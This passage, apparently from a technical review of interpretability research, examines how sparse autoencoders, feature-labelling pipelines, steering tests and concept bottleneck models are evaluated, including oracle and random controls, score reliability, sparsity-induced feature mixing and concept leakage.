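Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, measured how far SAEs break up such shapes. They collected Llama-3.1-8B activations for concepts such as colours, temperatures and years. A few principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) described each shape well. Keeping the activations fixed, they rebuilt the shapes from a gradually increasing number of SAE features. The SAEs needed far more features than the shapes have dimensions. Among the features for years, some responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

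This doesn't prove that the assumed form caused the failure. On artificial data built from known shapes, TopK SAEs represented each shape with a small group of features when about four features were active at once. The form therefore allows a compact solution, which the SAEs on Llama didn't learn. Bhalla and colleagues also say the mismatch alone is no reason to reject SAEs. A more direct swap would be to train a dictionary of multi-dimensional features on the same activations, with the same solver and a comparable limit on the size of the code.

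The weekday circle may not be a continuous curve. In *Spokes, not a Ring* (October 2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim drew a smooth closed curve through the average activations of the seven days and moved activations along it, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. At layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, the output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. An earlier study found smooth changes, but it moved the activations at a layer close to the output.

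They also looked for what the gaps between days might represent. One candidate was the time of day, but moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted, such as for a train's departure, by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction off the circle changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. Another candidate was uncertainty, but prompts that were ambiguous between two days mostly moved the activation toward the centre of the circle, not around it.

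On this evidence, the days are seven separate states that happen to form a circle, and an SAE with one feature for each day may describe them fairly well. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are already discrete, so colours might behave differently. They add that researchers don't fully understand why models are less sensitive in some regions, and that part of the pattern comes from the seven names being separate tokens.

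### Replacing the independence assumption

Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, kept the sparse sum but changed another assumption of SAE training, that the patches of an image are independent. A vision model divides an image into patches and computes an activation for each. The usual SAE loss sums the patches' separate losses, so shuffling the patches doesn't change it, and it doesn't reward a "grass" feature for covering a whole lawn instead of scattered parts of it. Neighbouring patches are not independent, however. In the vision model DINOv2, a patch's neighbours predict its activation better than the same number of random patches from the same image.

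Their Spatial-SAE keeps the sparse sum of directions but divides each patch's code into a smooth part s, for content shared with neighbours, and a local part r, for edges and small objects. The loss includes a new penalty on the smooth part:

(μ/2) Σ wᵢⱼ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²

The sum runs over pairs of neighbouring patches i and j, w is the weight of each pair, and μ scales the penalty. If "grass" has a strength of 5 in one patch and 0 in the next, the squared difference is 25, but if the strengths are 5 and 4, it is 1. Another term encourages the local parts of neighbouring patches to differ.

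Mencattini and colleagues ran 300 matched comparisons for each SAE type on artificial images with known features. The table shows how often the spatial version won.

| SAE type | MCC | F1 of the support | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| BatchTopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ReLU | 85.7% | 85.0% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |

These comparisons change more than the independence assumption, because the Spatial-SAE's encoder uses information from neighbouring patches, unlike an ordinary encoder. A cleaner swap compares the Spatial-SAE with the same network at μ = 0, which keeps the encoder but removes the spatial penalty. Adding the penalty raised F1 across the whole range of artificial images tested, by up to 6.9 points. So the independence assumption harms feature recovery, at least on data built so that neighbouring patches share concepts.

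On DINOv2, they measured how well the best feature for each labelled object class detected that class, as a percentage of a linear probe's score. For TopK, this rose from 57.5% to 65.4%. A score for how similar the codes are within a region of the image also rose, from 15.5 to 25.9, but the penalty directly encourages that similarity. The DINOv2 comparison is with ordinary SAEs, so some of the gain could come from the new encoder. Reconstruction became worse, mostly in fine detail, so a researcher who looked only at explained variance would have kept the independence assumption.

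## When a feature's description is wrong, is the feature or the describer at fault?

Labelling, the last of the four stages, has several parts. An automated pipeline collects texts that activate a feature, and a language model (the describer) writes a description from them. A second model (the scorer) then uses the description to predict how the feature behaves on other texts. Poor predictions lower the score, but we can't tell from the score alone which part failed.

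| Part | How it can lower the score | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Responds to several unrelated things | A function with a known meaning |
| Examples | Show only some of what activates the feature | Examples from someone who knows the answer |
| Describer | Misreads good examples | A person or a stronger model |
| Scorer | Misapplies a good description | A person, a stronger model or a test with known answers |

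*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of two of these faults. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was only "belt". Texts that a language model wrote from this description didn't activate the feature strongly. The feature is coherent, so the description is at fault. For another feature, the description captured the main concept, but unrelated texts also activated the feature. Puri and colleagues conclude that this feature mixes several concepts.

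Pipelines score descriptions in different ways:

- In simulation, the scorer predicts the feature's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation with the real strengths.
- In detection, the scorer decides which texts activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, the pipeline marks some tokens in each text, and the scorer decides whether they fit the description.
- For purity, the scorer judges which texts express the described concept. The score is high if those texts activate the feature more than all others do.

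### Features with a known meaning

A researcher can rule out a faulty feature by replacing it with an artificial one whose correct description they already know. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, tried this with a few synthetic "neuron puzzles", using a person's answers as a baseline. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, count 19 of these puzzles and offer over 2,000 functions. Some are numerical formulas or operations on strings. Others, called entity functions, output the probability a language model assigns to a word being related to a hidden concept.

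In one run, GPT-4 had to work out what an entity function for road transport detected by testing words it chose. The function returned 0.98 for "car", 0.41 for "bicycle", 0.13 for "train" and almost zero for "boat". After trying more vehicles, GPT-4 described the function as selective for ground transportation vehicles, which is nearly right.

To score a description, a fine-tuned model is given the description and three words, and predicts which word the function responds to. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

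Schwettmann and colleagues also varied the examples the describer started with. In one version, the describer chose all its own test inputs. In another, it started with ten inputs prepared by people, two related to the function and eight unrelated, and could then test more. The table shows the scores for entities and for relations, which map inputs to facts (for example, countries to capitals).

| | Entities, own inputs | Entities, inputs supplied | Relations, own inputs | Relations, inputs supplied |
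|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

For entities, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 raises the score by 0.17 when the describer has to find its own inputs, but by only 0.01 when people supply some. The interaction is 0.89 − 0.56 − 0.88 + 0.39 = −0.16, so using GPT-4 and supplying inputs mostly fix the same errors. GPT-3.5 could describe most entities once it had suitable examples, but had trouble finding them. The describers tended to start with simple words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal little about a function for arachnids. For relations, GPT-4 still scores 0.24 higher even with supplied inputs, so GPT-3.5 was also weak at describing them.

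GPT-4 failed on 48% of all functions when it wasn't supplied with inputs. Current models would probably do better, but the design is still useful because every failure must come from the examples, the describer or the scorer.

The choice of scoring test also matters. For string functions, GPT-4 had to return both a description and code. Only 23% of its programs reproduced the function exactly, but its descriptions scored 0.82 on the multiple-choice test. A vague description can pass that test if the wrong options are easy to rule out.

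FIND can't show how often real features are to blame, because all its functions have a short correct description. Real features may not.

### Replacing the describer

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2 and to score the descriptions by simulation. Just over 1,000 of them, or about 0.3%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. The describer was therefore responsible for some of the low scores.

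The describer wasn't responsible for all of the wrong descriptions. Training the explained model with different activation functions also raised the scores, which suggests that some neurons were hard to describe because of what they respond to. OpenAI's summary adds that a neuron might represent many concepts, or a single concept that people have no word for. Even a careful person would fail to describe such a neuron, so a human describer is only an approximate oracle.

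A high score doesn't prove that a description is right either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applies a stricter test to the same GPT-4 descriptions by checking whether each neuron fires on all texts that refer to the described concept and on no others. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates.

Puri and colleagues later swapped describers more systematically. When they replaced Llama-3.2-1B with GPT-4o as the describer, clarity, their measure of whether texts written from a description activate the feature, rose from 0.39 to 0.61, and purity rose from 0.35 to 0.73. Features that mix concepts are therefore harder to diagnose, since a poor description can lower purity even if the feature is good. Giving the describer 50 example texts instead of five raised clarity only from 0.56 to 0.60. Examples mattered much more in FIND,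 but the describers there had started with none.

Their data also allow a two-by-two comparison of describers and dictionaries. The table shows clarity for two Gemma Scope SAEs, each with descriptions from Neuronpedia and from an improved pipeline.

| | Neuronpedia's descriptions | Improved descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with 65,000 features | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| SAE with 16,000 features | 0.43 | 0.57 |

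Better descriptions add 0.14 to 0.17, and the smaller SAE adds 0.11 to 0.14. The interaction is only −0.03, so the two effects are nearly additive. Puri and colleagues suspect that the larger SAE divides concepts more finely, which makes them harder to describe, so its features aren't necessarily worse.

One experiment in *SAEExplainer* (2026) holds the features fixed and uses people as scorers. They read a description and two similar texts, then decided which text activated the feature. Descriptions from a specially trained describer helped them more than those from other methods, so at least some of the other methods' errors came from their describers. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) remove the describer instead. They adapt the usual scoring methods to work without a written description, so a bad description can't lower a good feature's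 score.

### How stable are the scores?

Comparing describers or SAEs is informative only if the scores are reliable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch et al., ICML 2026) tested their reliability by keeping the features fixed and changing parts of the pipeline around them. It used SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a larger open model. Separate experiments varied the text corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the describer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini) and the wording of the description.

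They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The ICC is 1 if each feature's score stays the same across pipelines, and near 0 if a feature's score varies far more from run to run than scores vary between features. In each cell, the first number is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

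| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Describer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Drawing new examples changes the scores far more than changing the describer does, except in fuzzing. The top ten features from two draws overlapped about as much as expected by chance. This instability doesn't show in the averages. For example, the mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora.

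The type of SAE explained at most 11% of the variance in scores, always less than the four pipeline choices combined. A low ICC can also mean that the features hardly differ in quality. A feature may score differently on Wikipedia and on computer code because it is specific to one of them, but the scores also changed between two collections of general web text, where that explanation is less likely. A low score from a single draw is therefore weak evidence that a particular feature is at fault.

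The study used Gemini Flash as the scorer throughout, so it can't show how much the scorer matters. Puri and colleagues did swap the scorer, and found that GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as not expressing a concept, 79% of those it rated as clearly expressing it, and only 45% of those it rated as partial matches.

### Scoring without reading the description

Some scoring tests can be passed without reading the feature's description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for features of GPT-2 small. In texts that activate the feature, the pipeline marks only the strongly active tokens, 1.9 on average. In the other texts, it marks a fixed number of tokens, which is usually higher and averages 3.6. A rule that is given this number and only counts marks had a balanced accuracy (the average of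 its accuracy on the two kinds of text) of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

A simpler rule that isn't given the number in advance still reached 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. The results on Gemma were inconclusive.

This doesn't prove that the language models used the shortcut. One of them, a Llama model, scored about the same after Chen removed the cues from the marks. Chen also doesn't show that published rankings of SAEs are wrong. But a score of 0.84 is weak evidence for a description if a rule that doesn't use the description can score higher.

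Chen's remedy includes a useful swap that deliberately makes the description worse, by replacing the correct one with a description of another feature. On texts cut at random positions, one scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activation strengths when given the right description, and 0.013 when given a wrong one. The difference of about 0.32 must come from the description. Some SAEs with random parts also get high description scores, which is another reason to run such controls.

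### Choosing a feature by its label or by data

Wrong labels matter most when someone relies on them to choose a feature. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of choosing. For each of four SAEs, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels and had a language model write texts that expressed each concept. One variant, SAE, uses the feature that has the label. The other, SAE-A, ignores the labels and uses 144 training examples to pick the feature that best separates texts with the concept from texts without it.

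On new texts, the mean AUC for detecting the concept rose from 0.695 with SAE to 0.917 with SAE-A, which chooses features by data instead of by label. A simple supervised method, the difference between average activations with and without the concept, reached 0.942. SAE-A therefore closed about 90% of the gap between SAE and the supervised method while using the same dictionary and encoder, so most of the apparent failure came from the labels rather than from a lack of useful features.

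However, the test is fairly easy. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, almost the same as SAE-A, so the result doesn't show that the chosen features capture more than vocabulary.

Wu and colleagues also used the features for steering, adding a feature's direction to the activations to bring a concept into the model's answers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low. Choosing the feature by data didn't help, as SAE-A, which does this, scored 0.157 and SAE scored 0.165. The difference of averages scored 0.239, and prompting the model scored 0.894. Wu and colleagues still attribute part of the poor SAE results to the automatic labels, which they say often miss high-level concepts.

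### Choosing a feature by its effect

A feature can detect a concept without causing the model to write about it. Describers usually see only the texts that activate a feature, so their descriptions may be right about its inputs and misleading about its effects. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, therefore select features by an output score:

1. List the 20 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most, according to the model's output weights.
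2. Run the model on a neutral prompt, such as "In my experience," with the feature strongly amplified.
3. Take the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens in the model's prediction. Multiply its probability by 1 − r/V, where r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary.
4. Subtract the same quantity without the amplification.

One feature in Gemma 2 had an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write about a girl's messy hair. Another responded reliably to the word "primary" but had an output score near zero. Amplifying it had no useful effect at moderate strengths and made the model repeat "school" over and over at high strength. Few features had both a high output score and a close match between the tokens that activate them and the tokens they promote.

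Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B, dropping features with low output scores. The table shows how much each repair improved the SAE results. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights.

| Repair | Before | After | Stronger methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose by data, detection | 0.695 | 0.917 | 0.942 (difference of averages) |
| Choose by data, steering | 0.165 | 0.157 | 0.894 (prompting) |
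| Drop low output scores, steering at layer 20 | 0.293 | 0.546 | 0.602 (LoRA), 1.075 (prompting) |
| Drop low output scores, steering at layer 31 | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.580 (LoRA), 1.072 (prompting) |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, measured against the scores Wu and colleagues had reported, 0.191 at layer 20 and 0.140 at layer 31. But when Arad and colleagues reran the test without any filter, using different instructions and possibly a more generous judge, the scores were 0.293 and 0.387. The filter therefore accounts for about 70% of the improvement at layer 20 and a quarter at layer 31, and the rest came from the rerun.

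The filter also drops concepts instead of finding better features for them, so it doesn't help someone who wants to steer toward a dropped concept. The SAE average covers only the concepts whose features pass, while the averages for LoRA and prompting cover all concepts. A fair comparison would rerun every method on the remaining concepts.

### Labels from people

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the describer with tags that users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, had given their own posts. They matched a feature to a tag such as "baseball" if the feature was active often enough in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They then discarded rare tags and features with low output scores, and kept the 50 best pairs.

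On several forums, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. Removing the output score from the selection made the results only modestly worse. So choosing features that match human labels well can find ones that affect the output, even without testing for that effect.

This seems to contradict the steering result for SAE-A, which also used labelled data to choose features. One likely reason for the difference is that SAE-A needed a feature for every concept on a fixed list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the best matches from a large pool and ignore tags without a good feature. They also used natural posts instead of texts written by a language model. Their result shows that the SAE contains some features that steer well, but it doesn't show that the SAE has one for any given concept.

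They also tested the choice of feature separately from the choice of label. The features they had selected steered better than random ones when both groups kept Neuronpedia's original labels, so this part of the gain came from the choice of features.

Some errors still come from the scorer. Amplifying a "spain" feature made the model write a code comment in Spanish, and the judge scored the comment zero for the concept.

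Other failures are probably not labelling errors. The same procedure didn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features with the highest statistical scores aren't the best set for steering, and that features close to a probe's direction often work about as well. This suggests that SAEs sometimes split a concept over several features. When they do, even a perfect label on one feature gives access to only part of the concept.

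### Directions without meanings

The features of artificial dictionaries like SynthSAEBench's have no meaning in words, so researchers can't use them to test a describer. FIND's functions have known meanings but no directions to learn, so it leaves out the dictionary and inference stages. Neither can show how errors in earlier stages affect labelling, such as how far a direction can tilt before its description becomes wrong. Tracr's compiled networks supply both names and directions, but they make inference trivial.

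A combined benchmark could use FIND's entity functions to decide which features each text activates, then build the activations from overlapping directions. Researchers could train an SAE on these activations and replace its dictionary, codes and descriptions with the correct ones, separately or together.

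## Why can a correct component score worse than a flawed one?

The score can fall when a researcher swaps in a correct component, even if the learned component was worse. The score may not measure correctness, or a constraint such as a limit on active features may make wrong answers score higher than right ones. Later stages may also have adapted to the learned component's errors. An oracle can also look too good if it uses information that the input doesn't contain, because no method could then match it.

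### A perfect SAE that loses to trained ones

SAEBench includes a test called spurious correlation removal (SCR). Suppose a probe learns to recognise doctors from biographies in which every doctor is a man and everyone else is a woman. The probe can succeed by detecting gender. SCR switches off the SAE features most associated with gender, usually ten, and measures how much this improves the probe on biographies where gender and profession are unrelated. If the SAE has isolated gender in a few features, switching them off should help a lot.

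In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), David Chanin ran an artificial version of this test, with features from SynthSAEBench in place of gender and profession. The perfect SAE, whose directions and strengths are correct by construction, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. None of the trained SAEs was close to perfect, with MCCs over directions from 0.56 to 0.79. With 500 features switched off, SAEs with higher MCCs generally had lower SCR scores (rank correlation −0.64). One possible reason is that the perfect SAE stores the unwanted attribute in one or two features, so switching off ten or more also removes information that the probe uses.

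In sparse probing, here with classifiers that use 16 SAE features, the problem is instead that easy concepts leave little room for improvement. When the concept was a single true feature, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99, so swapping in a perfect dictionary could add less than 0.01 to those scores, however bad the learned dictionary was. Using harder concepts, each combining two or three true features (such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098"), raised the rank correlation between probing accuracy and MCC from 0.49 to 0.87.

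### SAEs with random parts

Anton Korznikov and colleagues ran the opposite check in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026). They made part of an SAE random, trained the rest, and looked at how far the scores fell. They did this in three ways:

- With a frozen decoder, the feature directions keep their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
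- With a frozen encoder, the encoder's weights stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 160 active features. The probing score uses the single best feature for each concept, and the editing score comes from the RAVEL test.

| | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
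| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Feature descriptions scored 0.87 for SAEs with frozen parts and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, so good scores on these tests don't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

The second half of that conclusion is sound, but "match" is too strong. The headline comparison uses the frozen decoder as the baseline for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for editing. No single baseline did as well as full training on every test. Across three layers of two language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

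The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. If a random starting direction r is perpendicular to a true feature f, the direction 0.8r + 0.6f is within the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f, about as good as the worst trained SAEs in Chanin's audit. The soft-frozen result might therefore show that roughly right directions are enough to pass these tests. But editing still scored 0.68 when the limit was 0.95, which allows a similarity of at most about 0.31 with such a feature.

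Some of the ties are uninformative. At layer 19 of the same model, editing scored 0.51 with full training and between 0.49 and 0.51 with frozen parts. RAVEL averages how often the target attribute changes and how often the other attributes stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs in their toy experiment with uneven firing rates, where TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the features. These explained the same share of the variance, about 71%, but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. Even with equal firing rates, the BatchTopK SAE found 3 of the 3,200 features while explaining about two thirds of the variance.

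### Why a swap needs both controls

A perfect control shows whether a correct component scores well, and a random control shows how much of the score can be reached without learning. A test can pass one of these checks and fail the other. Chanin also tried two damaged versions of a Gemma Scope SAE. One kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder, giving each feature another feature's direction. The other had random weights and about the same number of active features as the original.

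| | Probing | Descriptions | Editing | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 |

SCR can rank a correct SAE below a flawed one, but only the perfect control shows this. Without that control, SCR would look excellent, because both kinds of damage reduce it to zero.

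Probing and description scores use only the encoder's output, so they don't change when the decoder is wrong. A researcher who corrected the decoder's dictionary but kept the encoder would see no gain on either test and might wrongly conclude that the dictionary had been fine.

Random weights also score far above zero on probing, which makes the usable range smaller than it appears. When both controls are available, a score S is easier to interpret after rescaling:

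(S − S_random) / (S_perfect − S_random)

For example, suppose the random control scores 0.74, the perfect control 0.99 and the learned SAE 0.86. The learned SAE has covered 48% of the distance between the two controls. A swap that raises its score to 0.88 covers another 8%. If the perfect control doesn't score highest, the rescaling makes no sense and the researcher needs a different test.

The random control should randomize only the part that the swap replaces. For a dictionary swap with a retrained encoder, the control should be an SAE with a frozen random decoder and a trained encoder, because an SAE with entirely random weights also lacks a trained encoder. For language models, only the random control is available, so the perfect control has to come from artificial data.

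Both controls also need repeated runs. Chanin estimates that two SCR scores on a large Gemma Scope SAE, each from a single run, must differ by about 0.03 for the difference to be meaningful, compared with about 0.01 for probing with five features.

### When a sparsity limit penalises the truth

Reconstruction error can favour a wrong dictionary even when inference is perfect. Suppose a model has two features with perpendicular unit directions f₁ and f₂. Half the inputs contain only f₁ and the other half contain both, always at strength 1. The SAE has two directions, no offset, and a limit of one active feature per input.

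| Dictionary | Error on f₁ | Error on f₁ + f₂ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ and f₂ (true) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| f₁ and (f₁ + f₂)/√2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the true dictionary, the SAE has to leave out one of the two features when it rebuilds f₁ + f₂, which gives a squared error of 1. The other dictionary has a direction for the sum, so it can rebuild it exactly with a strength of √2. Its MCC over directions is only 0.85, because its second direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with f₂. A researcher who swapped in the true dictionary would see the average error rise from 0 to 0.5.

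If the SAE may use two features, the true dictionary also reaches zero error, so reconstruction error can't distinguish it from the mixed dictionary. Replacing the limit with an L1 penalty doesn't solve the problem. When both dictionaries reconstruct the inputs exactly, the average total strength is 1.5 for the true dictionary and 1.21 for the mixed one, so the mixed one gets the lower penalty.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, prove a more general version of this result. If two perpendicular features sometimes occur together and an SAE can activate only one latent, the dictionary with the lowest error mixes the features. They also prove that when the limit on active latents is too low, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum, so training moves away from it even if it starts there.

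They confirmed this in a small experiment with five features, two of which were active on average. One feature tended to occur with the other four. An SAE that started from the true dictionary but could use only 1.8 features on average added some of that feature's direction to the other four. When the feature tended not to occur with the others, the SAE subtracted some of its direction from them. In a language model, a "French poetry" feature might therefore have a little of the "Harry Potter" direction subtracted from it.

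A larger experiment had 50 features, with an average of 11 active. When limited to five active features, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true dictionary had 4.88. Anyone who compared the two by reconstruction at equal sparsity, as most SAE papers do, would reject the SAE with the true dictionary.

It is less clear how often this affects real SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that dictionaries trained with about 100 active features reconstructed better than those trained with about 10, even when gradient pursuit could use only 10. If mixing were the main effect, the dictionaries trained with about 10 should have reconstructed better.

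The remedy is to compare dictionaries at a limit on active features that the true codes satisfy. On artificial data, the right number of active features is known, though it depends on the size of the SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reason that an SAE with room for only the 25 most frequent of the 50 features should use about 7.6 active features instead of 11. The limit can also be too high, because an SAE with too many active features mixes them too.

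For real models, they suggest training SAEs at several limits and measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of dictionary directions. Mixing makes directions more alike, so this similarity should be lowest near the right limit. On layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the similarity rose sharply below about 200 active features, and probing accuracy peaked at about the same point. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100. But the minimum can be very broad, so the method is better at ruling out limits that are too low than at finding the best one.

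Raising the limit on an existing SAE may not be enough to fix its features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training with a limit that was too low and gradually corrected it, many features stayed wrong. Starting too high and then lowering it worked. A learned dictionary can therefore still have wrong features from an earlier limit when a researcher tests it under the right one.

### Later stages that have adapted to errors

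Concept bottleneck models provide the clearest evidence of adaptation. These networks first predict a list of human concepts, then make a final prediction from that list alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained them to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. When an oracle replaced just two predicted concepts with their true values at test time, the typical error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3.

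The benefit depended on how the two stages had been trained:

- In the independent version, the final stage learned from true concepts. Its error was 0.435 with predicted concepts, slightly the worst of the three, but it was the best once the oracle had replaced all ten.
- In the sequential version, the final stage learned from the first stage's predictions. Its error with predicted concepts was 0.418.
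- In the joint version, both stages learned together, which also gave 0.418.

The final stages of the sequential and joint versions were trained on flawed predictions, so true concepts were unlike the inputs they had learned from. In a joint model that gave little weight to concept accuracy during training, replacing the predictions with true concepts slightly increased the error.

An ordinary SAE resembles the joint version because its encoder and decoder are trained together. A probe trained on an SAE's codes resembles the final stage of the sequential version. In both cases, a correct input may score badly at first only because the next part was not trained on correct inputs.

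A correct value may also need converting into the form that the next stage takes. Koh and colleagues had this problem in a second task, identifying bird species from attributes such as wing colour. The final stages of the sequential and joint models took unbounded scores, not yes-or-no answers, so the researchers inserted a score at the 95th percentile of the training data for a true "yes" and one at the 5th for a "no". A joint model that passed on probabilities rather than scores responded better to corrections, but its error without corrections was higher, at 22.4% compared with 19.9%.

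The remedy is again to retrain the later stage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) bases a score on this. The score is the accuracy of a final stage retrained on true concepts, minus the accuracy of the original final stage on the same concepts. Suppose a model is 80% accurate with predicted concepts, 70% with true ones, and 90% with true ones after retraining. Swapping in true concepts lowers accuracy by 10 points at first, but after retraining, accuracy is 10 points higher than it was with predicted concepts. The score is 20 points, which is the accuracy lost because the original final stage was mismatched to the true concepts.

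### Flawed parts that carry extra information

Sometimes retraining doesn't recover the loss. For example, a model might have to tell crows from ravens using only a predicted score for "black wings". Both birds have black wings, but the first stage gives crows 0.9 and ravens 0.7. The final stage learns to answer "crow" above 0.8 and is always right. An oracle then replaces every score with 1. If the two birds are equally common, accuracy drops to 50%, and retraining can't raise it because the true value is the same for both.

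Researchers call this leakage: the learned concept contains information that the true concept doesn't. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal condition for this kind,

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I is mutual information, Ĉ is the learned concept, C is the true one and Y is the answer. In the bird example, the learned score carries one bit about the species and the true value carries none.

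Leakage can let a flawed component score higher than an oracle. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor using true concepts. For the crows and ravens, that is 50 points. In an SAE, the equivalent would be a "legal text" feature whose exact strength also depends on the document's language. A probe for language might rely on that dependence, and would then do worse with the true strengths.

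Most researchers have treated leakage as a defect to remove. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalised excess information during training, and the resulting models' accuracy rose steadily as true concepts replaced predicted ones. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that some leakage is necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. A model without the concept "scales" may be unable to recognise reptiles unless information about scales reaches it some other way. The proposed solution is to keep the leakage but also train the model to answer correctly when true values replace its predictions for all the listed concepts.

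The training that Espinosa Zarlenga proposes protects the model when every concept is correct, but not when only some are. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, tested this on bird photos. They gave each model 50 of the 312 available concepts and corrected them one at a time in 512 random orders. Without the special training, correcting all 50 increased the average loss by 0.0198. With it, correcting all 50 reduced the loss by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the orders the model still did worse at some point than it had with no corrections.

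This is probably because this training includes lists of predicted concepts and lists of true ones, but no lists that mix the two. Verghese and colleagues added a penalty for any single correction that increases the loss. This reduced the share of orders with a harmful point to 51.4%, and the average worst increase in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78%. The harm was small on average even before the penalty, so these results are mainly a reason for caution when interpreting small losses.

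An oracle swap usually corrects only part of the method, replacing one stage or some of the features and leaving the rest unchanged. If the score falls, the researcher can retrain the later stages with the oracle in place. If the score then recovers, the later stages had probably adapted to the old part's errors. If it stays low, and the later stages are flexible enough to use the correct values, the old part was probably supplying something useful that the correct values lack.

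### Oracles that know more than the input contains

In the bird data, an oracle can also set an impossible standard. Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes, so an oracle could report the colour of a bird's belly in a photo taken from behind. A detector could learn that colour from the photo only by first identifying the species. The researchers avoided most of this problem by correcting only visible attributes. They still call their results optimistic, because using these labels means assuming that all birds of a species look alike and that experts never misidentify an attribute.

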